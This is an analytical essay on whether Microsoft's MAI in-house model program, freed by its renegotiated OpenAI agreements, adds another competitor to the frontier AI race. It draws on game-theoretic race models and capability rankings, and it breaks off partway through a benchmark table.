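# Does Microsoft's in-house model program add another racer to the AI frontier?

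## What is Microsoft building, and what freed it to build it?

For years Microsoft, the American software and cloud-computing company, got its most capable AI from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Since late 2025 it has been free to pursue the most advanced systems on its own, and it now trains large models under the name MAI, for Microsoft AI. Microsoft adds another racer to the AI frontier if it is close enough to the leaders, and independent enough, that they change their pace or their caution because of it, but it may mostly reproduce what others already have. The fair comparison is with a world in which Microsoft had kept buying its models.

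### How developers make a frontier model

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. A model that leads the field in spring can be unremarkable by winter as newer models overtake it. Most frontier models are large language models, which are programs that read and produce text and have been trained to write software, work through mathematics and operate other programs.

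Each model consists of parameters, internal numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have trillions of them. Pre-training is the first and biggest stage. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and code, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For MAI-Base-1, the foundation of Microsoft's first reasoning model, this stage used about 30 trillion tokens, according to Lockwood's notes on the model. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

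Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Semafor that the practice environments are essentially games, and that the hard part is turning messy office work into something with a score. A company that announces a finished base model therefore still has much work to do before it has a product.

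Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or more loosely in chips multiplied by time. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft's latest large pre-training run, for a model called MAI-Base-2, used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors for 38 days. That is about 608,000 chip-days, a crude unit because newer chips do more work in a day than older ones.

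Developers care about compute because using more of it has, so far, tended to produce better models. In his June 2026 conference speech, which Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) transcribes, Suleyman said, "Intelligence is now a function of compute." He expects the compute behind frontier models to grow another thousandfold within a few years. His budget depends on that forecast, but even if compute grows only half that much, a contractual ceiling on training compute could keep a company's models away from the frontier.

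Microsoft's large language models also share a design called a mixture of experts. The model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, the experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Microsoft's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), gives that model about 1 trillion parameters in total and 35 billion active at a time. Lockwood lists 512 experts, 8 of them active. The active share of all parameters, 3.5%, is higher than 8 in 512 because parts of the network outside the experts run every time. The total bears on how much a model can store, and the active count largely sets what it costs to run, but neither number measures ability. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 80 billion active, nearly three times its predecessor's total and a little over twice its active count.

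### The agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, beginning an exclusive partnership that Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) describes as one of the strongest in the industry. By March 2025 its backing had reached about $13 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In return, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, and developers built on those models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

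The partnership also limited Microsoft's own research, though accounts differ on how much. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, wrote that the deal barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as an individual human at most cognitive tasks. Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI*, relaying a Business Insider interview, adds that the ban would have run until 2030 and had left Microsoft with smaller models and post-training work. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports a narrower limit, that Microsoft could not develop AGI *using OpenAI's research*. The narrower version fits better with the restriction that survived into the next contract. Suleyman's interviews point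 to the broader one, and he had to work under the restriction, but he also had an interest in presenting the change as a liberation.

Goldman and Kahn report that the agreement also capped how large a model Microsoft could train, with a threshold in FLOPS. Suleyman told them, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation." They explain FLOPS as calculations per second, which is a measure of hardware speed, but a cap on a training run only makes sense as a total number of operations. They don't give a figure for the threshold.

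The cap did not stop Microsoft from training models. *Meet MAI-1*, Holmes's report for the technology publication The Information, described an in-house model, supervised by Suleyman, that was large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft also released its first MAI models while the old terms still held. But those terms did not allow it to try to build the most capable models, or to scale its training runs beyond the cap.

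Suleyman did not always present the restriction as a hardship. Earlier in 2025 he described a plan to stay three to six months behind OpenAI and "play a very tight second". Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom* contrasts that line with his very different language that November. He may have preferred the cheaper strategy at the time, but how quickly he dropped it once the contract changed suggests that he was presenting a restriction as a choice.

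That change came on 28 October 2025, when Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published a joint statement. Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. Microsoft's resulting stake was worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent of the company counting all owners, which implies a value of about $500 billion for OpenAI as a whole. Without the dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5 percent.

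The most important line in the statement for the MAI program is that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties." But if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared that AGI exists, the resulting models are subject to compute thresholds, which the companies described as significantly larger than the systems behind the leading models of the day. The old cap therefore survived in a much looser form, and only for work that draws on OpenAI's property. On the published terms, a model that Microsoft builds from its own data and methods has no compute limit. This may be one reason, besides the commercial ones it gives, that Microsoft has since been so insistent that it builds everything from scratch.

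Under the rest of the October deal, Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products, now through 2032. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft now had "a best-of-both environment", free to pursue superintelligence alone while still working closely with OpenAI. When OpenAI later announced new funding and new partners, the two companies issued another joint statement saying the October terms stood.

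They stood until 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that ended the exclusivity. OpenAI may now serve all its products to customers on any cloud, although they still ship first on Azure in most circumstances. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Under the October terms, those payments would have ended when the experts verified AGI, so much less money now depends on how AGI is defined.

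The April amendment gave more freedom to OpenAI than to Microsoft, which already had permission to pursue AGI. Microsoft lost the assurance that rival clouds could not sell the same OpenAI models, which gives it a new reason to want its own. The April announcement doesn't mention the compute thresholds, so it is unclear whether they still apply. It also gives no new percentage for Microsoft's stake, saying only that Microsoft remains a major shareholder. Microsoft is building rivals to the products of a company in which it held more than a quarter when the figure was last published.

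### What Microsoft has built since

Microsoft's in-house model program began before the company gained its present freedom to build models. Microsoft hired Suleyman, the scientist Karén Simonyan and other researchers from the start-up Inflection in March 2024. In August 2025 it released MAI-Voice-1, which generates speech, and MAI-1-preview, a language model. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils First In-House MAI Models* reports that the language model was trained on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the generation before the GB200. MAI-1-preview started in about thirteenth place for text on LMArena, a public site where users compare answers from competing models. Microsoft presented the two models as a complement to its partners' models and said it would send each task to whichever model suited it.

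On 6 November 2025, nine days after the October agreement, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with himself as leader and Simonyan as chief scientist. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks, and "AGI" to mean AI that matches it. He told Axios that he was expanding the team and looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft's self-sufficiency effort had been under way for about a year, and conceded that the company would need several more years to be fully on the path to the frontier.

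In February 2026, Suleyman gave the Financial Times the interview that linked the term "self-sufficiency" to the program. OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties* quotes him as saying "We have to develop our own foundation models, which are at the absolute frontier" and calling for gigawatt-scale computing. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which developers build many products.) Suleyman attributed the change of strategy to the October restructuring.

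On 17 March, Microsoft merged the consumer and commercial versions of Copilot, its AI assistant, and put Jacob Andreou in charge of both. Until then, Suleyman had also been responsible for the consumer version. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) noted that the change left him to concentrate on new models. Fortune (2026) quoted a memo in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that the company was "doubling down on our superintelligence mission" with the talent and compute for models that have a real effect on its products. The move can be read as a promotion for the model program or a demotion for Suleyman, but either way it gave the program a full-time head.

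Microsoft presented its first large batch of results on 2 June 2026 at Build, its developer conference. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven models, with the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 as the flagship. MAI-Code-1-Flash, which has only 5 billion active parameters, writes software inside Microsoft's programming tools. The others handle images, transcription and speech, though one, a faster voice model, was still to come. For the first time, developers could adjust the weights (the parameters) of MAI models themselves, through Microsoft's platform, Foundry, or outside hosting companies. Microsoft also agreed to develop a health model with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital system, which will own the model.

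The "hill-climbing machine" of the title is the organisation. Suleyman means a lab that improves its models cycle after cycle through small teams, short deadlines and testable goals, with more compute each time. He presents the seven models as early output from that lab, which seems the right way to judge them, because Microsoft could drop them all and still have the data pipelines, training software and staff. He also told Semafor that Microsoft "got here in six months", which is true only if he is counting from the formation of the superintelligence team. The models of August 2025, and whatever the Inflection group learned in the year and a half before that team existed, also contributed to the result.

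By the summer Microsoft was putting MAI models into Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. On 15 October it reported that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 in the August and September run described above. The model was then still in post-training. The run used about twice as many GB200 processors as the 8,192 that Lockwood gives for MAI-Base-1. Microsoft said the model beat the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) that it had tried in internal tests, and that it plans to license the weights to trusted partners.

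Microsoft announced its latest models in a speech at its Ignite conference in November. *Frontalangriff auf OpenAI und Anthropic* (Gerke, 2026) describes several specialized models: MAI Code 2 and a lighter Flash version for programming, MAI Image 2.7, MAI Realtime 1 for spoken conversation, and MAI Cyber 2 Flash for finding and helping to fix security holes. Another model, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, chooses which model should handle a request, so that expensive models run only when a task needs them. Microsoft promoted the models mainly on price, and the comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic were its own. *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Focuses on Building Complete Enterprise AI Stack* (ANI, 2026) reports that Nadella welcomed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Meta's newest models to Foundry in the same speech.

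### What Microsoft says it wants

Microsoft calls its goal humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defined it as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, and described systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". These would be powerful but bounded tools with real restrictions on their autonomy, and medical diagnosis was the leading example. Suleyman argued that narrower systems would be easier to control. He wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring account of how to guarantee the safety of an unbounded superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The following month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025).

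In the essay, Suleyman writes that "we reject narratives about a race to AGI". The day he published it, he also told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser and an advocate of fast development with little regulation, was "totally right, we should accelerate", provided this caused no harm. These positions are just about compatible. A developer can reject the idea of a race and still work as fast as it thinks is safe, and the essay does put avoiding harm ahead of acceleration. But competitors respond to a company's models, budgets and hiring, which don't show whether it objects to the word "race".

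Microsoft's definition of humanist superintelligence has also shifted. By June 2026 it no longer included the focus on specific domains such as medicine or energy. If Microsoft had stuck to narrow systems in those fields, it would have had only a weak claim to be a frontier developer. In the Build speech, the term meant state-of-the-art AI that serves people and organisations and does not replace them, a goal most AI companies could endorse. MAI-Base-2 is a general-purpose base model, and the talk of the "absolute frontier" is about general capability. The Ignite models, by contrast, are cheap and specialised.

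Some of this comes from a difference between two executives. Nadella talks mostly about economics. He told investors in July that any model can be swapped for another, and at Ignite he spoke of matching intelligence to the task at the best cost. Suleyman wants the best models in the world, though he also told Semafor that Microsoft could be the cheapest developer at the frontier. If Microsoft followed only Nadella's logic, it might stay some months behind the leaders and undercut them on price.

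In an interview for Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026), Suleyman said, "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art", a target he set for text, images and audio. In a June interview with VentureBeat, reposted in NextGen Gadgets AI's *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026), he said that Microsoft, looking out "to 2030 and beyond", must be able "to build the absolute frontier" itself as well as buy other companies' models. He called this a long transition and gave no deadline for it, so the 2027 target is the one outsiders can check.

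## When does one more developer count as one more racer?

Meeting the 2027 target would bring Microsoft close to the frontier, but Microsoft would become a racer only if other developers reacted. Aiming to build advanced AI is not enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey by Baum that counted 72 research programs on AGI in 37 countries, and few of them can have changed anyone else's plans. A company's own labels are also weak evidence that it is a racer. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* quotes Nadella on the shift from "consuming a frontier model to fully participating at the frontier", and Microsoft AI (2026) headed its October post "Frontier Pre-training".

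### Two worlds to compare

A better test is to compare Microsoft today with a world in which it kept buying its models. In that world it would still own its share of OpenAI, hold its licence, and build data centres to rent to whoever trains large models. It would also have a choice of suppliers. The News' *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence* lists xAI, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs among the developers whose models Microsoft hosts, and mentions reports that it tried Anthropic's Claude on Office tasks. Microsoft would probably also have continued building small models and doing post-training, since the old OpenAI terms left room for both. It would not have the large pre-training runs or the organisation that designs them.

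The two worlds also diverge slowly. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, told Foley (2026, *Microsoft 2.5*) that self-sufficiency is a long-term mission. A comparison at the end of 2026 shows only the start of whatever difference the program will make.

That difference could show up through five channels:

- **Researchers.** Microsoft may hire people who would otherwise work at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. This could slow those companies as easily as it speeds up Microsoft.
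- **Compute.** Microsoft's training runs may use chips that another developer would have rented, or chips that nobody would have bought otherwise.
- **New capability.** Microsoft may reach something before anyone else would have, or find a cheaper method that others copy.
- **Rivals' speed.** Other developers may release sooner, spend more or test less because Microsoft is close. Economists who study research races find that rivals can spur each other on, and also that laggards can lose heart.
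- **Agreement on limits.** If developers try to slow down together, Microsoft becomes one more company that has to agree and that the others have to trust.

Whether a developer counts as another racer depends on how it affects its rivals' speed and their ability to agree on limits. It could speed them up without setting any records, for instance by selling nearly the same product at a third of the price. A developer that used many chips and researchers without speeding up its rivals would be an expensive follower.

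### The case that Microsoft only replicates

Microsoft's own statements support much of the sceptics' case. In June, Suleyman told Semafor that his models were level with "what was state of the art just a few months ago", which fairly describes a follower. Other developers are already about that far behind the frontier, and some give their models away. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If Microsoft reaches a capability level several months late, anyone who wants that capability can probably download it already, or will soon be able to.

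OpenAI also has a closer rival in Anthropic, so it's hard to see what OpenAI would do differently because a third or sixth company is some months behind. Inside Microsoft's products, MAI models replace models that Microsoft would have bought. That shifts profit from one company to another and lowers some bills, but it doesn't move the frontier. Most of the chips and researchers MAI uses would have gone into frontier models anyway, at OpenAI or another Azure customer.

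Most of this argument may be right, but it is weakest on inputs. Copying a frontier model takes the same kinds of people and chips as building one, so the program could raise salaries and chip prices even if it only replicated existing models. The claim that nobody hurries because of Microsoft also needs an explanation of what makes developers hurry.

### A model of the race

The standard starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, with all values between 0 and a maximum m (μ in the paper) equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

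The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term e is "enmity", or how much a team minds someone else winning. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum m sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. At m = 2, the gap between the best and worst possible capability draws is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. At m = 10, dropping precautions gains a team very little by comparison.

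**Hidden capabilities.** Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε. Averaged over the team's possible capabilities, its chance of winning rises by ε/m, regardless of the number of rivals. The AI works with probability s, and the team then gets 1 if it won and 1 − e if another team won, so winning is worth s × e more than losing. The gain from cutting is therefore ε × s × e / m.

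The cost comes in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. There it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

s × e / m = 1/n, so s = m / (n × e)

Safety can't go above 1, so teams take full precautions whenever m is at least n × e, which matches the formula in the report. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and being reckless has a downside for a team only if it wins.

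**Public capabilities.** Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the top team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team has to set its safety just below s − Δ to win. Its AI would then work with probability s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). So it lets the leader win as long as s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it picks s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. This also agrees with Armstrong and colleagues.

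With m = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Teams | Safety, hidden capabilities | Disaster risk, hidden | Average disaster risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 60% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 0.22 | 78% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 80% | 82% |

When capabilities are hidden, going from five teams to six cuts safety from 0.40 to 0.33, while going from nine to ten cuts it by only about 0.02. Each added team reduces safety by less than the one before, mostly because safety is already lower.

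The public column averages over all the capabilities that the teams might have drawn, so it doesn't show how much a new team's effect on a particular race depends on its capability. Suppose the top two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.5, which gives the leader a safety of 0.3. If a sixth team arrives in last place with a capability of 1.0, the leader's safety doesn't change, because it depends only on the gap to the second team. If the new team arrives at 1.7, the gap and the leader's safety both fall to 0.1. If it arrives at 2.0, it takes the lead and wins with a safety of 0.2.

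A sixth team with the same chances as the others has a one in three chance of landing in the top two. In those cases the risk goes up by about 13 percentage points on average, which accounts for the whole rise in average risk from 67% to 72%. In the other two thirds of cases, the newcomer doesn't change the risk. If the replication argument is right, Microsoft is in effect in those two thirds.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out an in-between case, where each team knows only its own capability. In that case, an extra team can reduce the danger if capability matters enough. With m = 4 and e = 0.5, their formula gives a disaster risk of 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only teams with low capability take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of them.

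These percentages are not forecasts, because the answer depends on m and e, and the report does not estimate either for the real industry. With m = 10 and hidden capabilities, all teams take full precautions whether there are five or six, so the sixth adds no risk.

### What Microsoft's stake in OpenAI does to enmity

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity towards every other, though they note in a footnote that this could vary. Microsoft is a good reason to let it vary, since it owns a large part of a rival.

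Suppose Microsoft cared only about money and the winner took the whole prize. With its last published stake of about 27 percent, Microsoft would collect 0.27 of the prize if OpenAI won, so its enmity towards OpenAI would be 0.73 rather than 1. Microsoft's licence lowers that further. According to HotHardware, it covers models built after AGI, so Microsoft could sell products based on the winning system. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft also lower the enmity, but less than they used to, because HotHardware reports that they are capped at $38 billion. Microsoft would reach that cap quickly if OpenAI won as dramatically as in the race model.

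In the public case, only the second-place team's enmity matters, because the leader is guarding against that team. If OpenAI led Microsoft by 0.3, Microsoft's enmity of 0.73 would let OpenAI maintain a safety level of 0.3/0.73, or 0.41, while an unconnected rival would force it down to 0.30. So Microsoft chasing OpenAI is a milder threat than an unconnected rival of the same strength. If Microsoft led and OpenAI chased, the full enmity would apply, because OpenAI has no comparable stake in Microsoft's models. If Microsoft were chasing Google, its OpenAI shares wouldn't reduce its enmity.

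The overall effect is small because the stake reduces enmity in only one of the thirty one-way relationships among six teams. To offset the arrival of a sixth team in the hidden case, every team's enmity towards every other would have to fall from 1 to 0.83. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a broader arrangement, in which developers agree beforehand to share extreme profits. The teams have a reason to want such an agreement, since with six teams and e = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.06 from the race, compared with 0.17 if all of them took full precautions.

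It also matters whose enmity we count. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider, says Suleyman told a staff meeting in October that Microsoft's new base model was better than OpenAI's. The report notes that criticizing OpenAI could reduce the value of Microsoft's stake in it. Microsoft's shareholders might be content with an OpenAI victory, but the people who run the MAI program seem less likely to be.

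The program changed the number of teams but not the stake, which would exist either way. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. The old partnership worked a bit like a merger, because only OpenAI trained frontier models, and Microsoft's program partly undoes that. The researchers thought dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. Microsoft still knows about OpenAI's capabilities. Suleyman told the same meeting that the comparison used confidential information about OpenAI's models.

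### How crowded the frontier already is

The effect of one more team depends on how many are already racing, and that number varies a lot with the definition of a racer. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks.

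The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times and takes it as a sign of much fiercer competition. That overstates it somewhat, because Epoch counts a new leader even when a lab overtakes its own model, as OpenAI sometimes did, for example when o1 replaced o1-mini. Epoch also counts any increase, even one within the margin of error. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record passed from one lab to another, and its count runs later than Epoch's.

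Epoch AI's table also shows roughly who was near the top in June 2026. The last column converts score gaps into months at 14 points a year, the rate at which Epoch says the frontier has advanced since September 2024.

| Developer | Recent flagship | ECI score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
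| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

This table is an old snapshot, and Globaia now puts the frontier at 174. The months are approximate because the margins of error are several points wide. But the table supports three reasonable counts. Two developers were level at the top, five American developers were within a year of it, and adding the four Chinese companies makes nine. The American group matters because, according to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

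Microsoft would therefore be the sixth developer if the leaders worry only about American rivals, or the tenth if they also worry about China. China's actual lag is a separate and contested question. In the hidden case, a sixth team lowers safety by 0.07 and a tenth by 0.02. If only the top two and Google count as racers today, a fourth would lower safety by 0.17.

It isn't clear which information case fits. Anyone can test a released model, which initially suggests the public case, where the gap between first and second matters. In June that gap was 0.3 points. Nobody knows how the index translates into the race model's units, but if the gap is already close to zero, the leader has almost no safety margin left for an entrant to remove. This is probably the race model's best support for the view that Microsoft is irrelevant.

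The margins of error for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, and both companies surely have unreleased models. If the leaders don't know who is ahead, the industry is closer to the hidden case, where every additional team counts as another racer.

### What the race model leaves out

In the race model, teams are equal until chance determines their capabilities. Microsoft, by contrast, entered late with a great deal of money, and its rivals know roughly where it started. The model also has a single finish line and no customers, and each team chooses only once. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions, which changes the effect of adding a developer.

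Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks at speed rather than precautions. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making stronger models. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but speed adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay removes enough of that risk. Gan calls this minimum the hurdle:

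hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The N × r term appears because a lab counts only its own fraction of the danger its speed creates. The other term is the reward for taking the prize from rivals.

In Gan's example the hurdle is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The labs respond by putting 11%, 50% and 95% of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. A fifth lab leaves it at 81%, because the other four are already going as fast as they can. The newcomer adds no risk here for a different and bleaker reason than in the 2013 model. The numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting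 group, and Gan set κ so that three labs would choose 50%.

The result also depends on an assumption about how total risk changes with the number of labs. Gan's main version holds the industry's total risk constant at a given pace, so each new lab carries a smaller share of it and cares less about it. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of risk, the prize part of the hurdle peaks at three labs and then declines. Labs may then slow down a little as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates because there are more labs where something can go wrong. Under that version, Microsoft's entry could make the world less safe even if no lab sped up.

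Gan also assumes that each new lab brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose 2026 work Gan summarises, assume a fixed pool and find that dividing it among more labs shifts compute towards speed. The predicted effect of Microsoft's program therefore depends partly on whether its chips add to the total compute available.

A follower gets more weight in Gan's contest than in the 2013 public case, because the odds depend smoothly on arrival dates and a lab that is six months late still has a chance. With Gan's value of κ, a fourth lab arriving six months after three evenly matched labs wins about 17% of the time, and the chance for each of the other three drops from 33% to 27%. They would notice that drop, but it is less clear whether they would speed up, for the reasons just given.

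Real developers see what their rivals do and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms just race. If it is high enough, they can settle into a pattern in which the follower always races, while the leader gets some distance ahead of the safety research and then pauses until either the research or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they can pause together. The leader can therefore keep holding back after another company catches up, but only if that company holds back too.

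This reverses one of the 2013 findings. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, since they can use information about their rivals to decide how much safety to cut. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model move only once and can't respond to each other. In November, Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reported that Suleyman had published MAI-Base-2's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting the next token, on OpenAI's own test. Publishing that result is a provocation in a one-shot race, but it may make cooperation possible in a repeated one, which seems closer to how these companies behave.

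Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models firms that can't be sure a rival would ever stop. When firms have little trust that their rivals would stop, none of them stops, and disaster is certain to happen eventually. The proof covers only two firms, but another developer is presumably one more company whose willingness to stop the others have to judge. Disaster in this model depends only on the most advanced firm, so a follower can do harm only by affecting what the leader does.

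Whether that is right is a major point of disagreement. The 2013 model also leaves out any dangerous AI that a losing team builds later. But a developer six months behind the frontier will reach today's dangerous capabilities in about six months, with its own standards of caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* invokes the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that when several actors can each cause an outcome alone, the least cautious one determines whether it happens. If that describes advanced AI, Microsoft's caution matters more than its rank, and it would be wrong to dismiss a sixth-placed entrant.

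There is a little evidence that falling behind makes people less careful. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. This is weak evidence about a company with a board and lawyers, because the participants were individuals in a two-player game who each bore the risk alone. *To regulate or not* (2019) also distinguishes races that will finish soon from those with a distant finish, because the advantage of skipping safety steps differs between them.

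**Customers.** The 2013 model has no buyers, whereas Microsoft is one of OpenAI's most important ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that bargain with a provider over the fee for access to its model, and both sides decide how much to invest in safety. A buyer with a tolerable model of its own can refuse a bad price, so the MAI program could let Microsoft pay OpenAI less even if its models never led the field. OpenAI would then have less money to spend on its next model, so a program that only replicated existing models could slow a leader down slightly. It could also push OpenAI to stay far enough ahead that Microsoft has to keep buying.

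## How close are Microsoft's models to the frontier?

The lead OpenAI would need to keep depends on how good Microsoft's models already are. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft, which chose the tests, ran them and wrote some of them. The results that are hardest for outsiders to check tend to be the most flattering.

The public has ranked a few MAI models by voting on Arena. In August 2025, MAI-1-preview placed thirteenth for text, behind models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI* (2025). That made Microsoft seventh among developers at best. Microsoft has done much better in image generation, which is a separate skill. In June 2026, MAI-Image-2.5 was second on the Arena image benchmark, behind an OpenAI model and ahead of Google's, according to The Decoder's *Build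 2026* (2026).

### MAI-Thinking-1 in June

The technical report *MAI-Thinking-1*, published on 2 June 2026 with the reasoning model of the same name, is Microsoft's fullest account of any of its models. It gives scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can mark. In SWE-Bench Pro and the older SWE-Bench Verified, a model has to change real software projects, and automated tests check the result. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students.

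Here are the scores in percent, next to those of two leading closed models from early 2026 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers:

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 55.4 | – |
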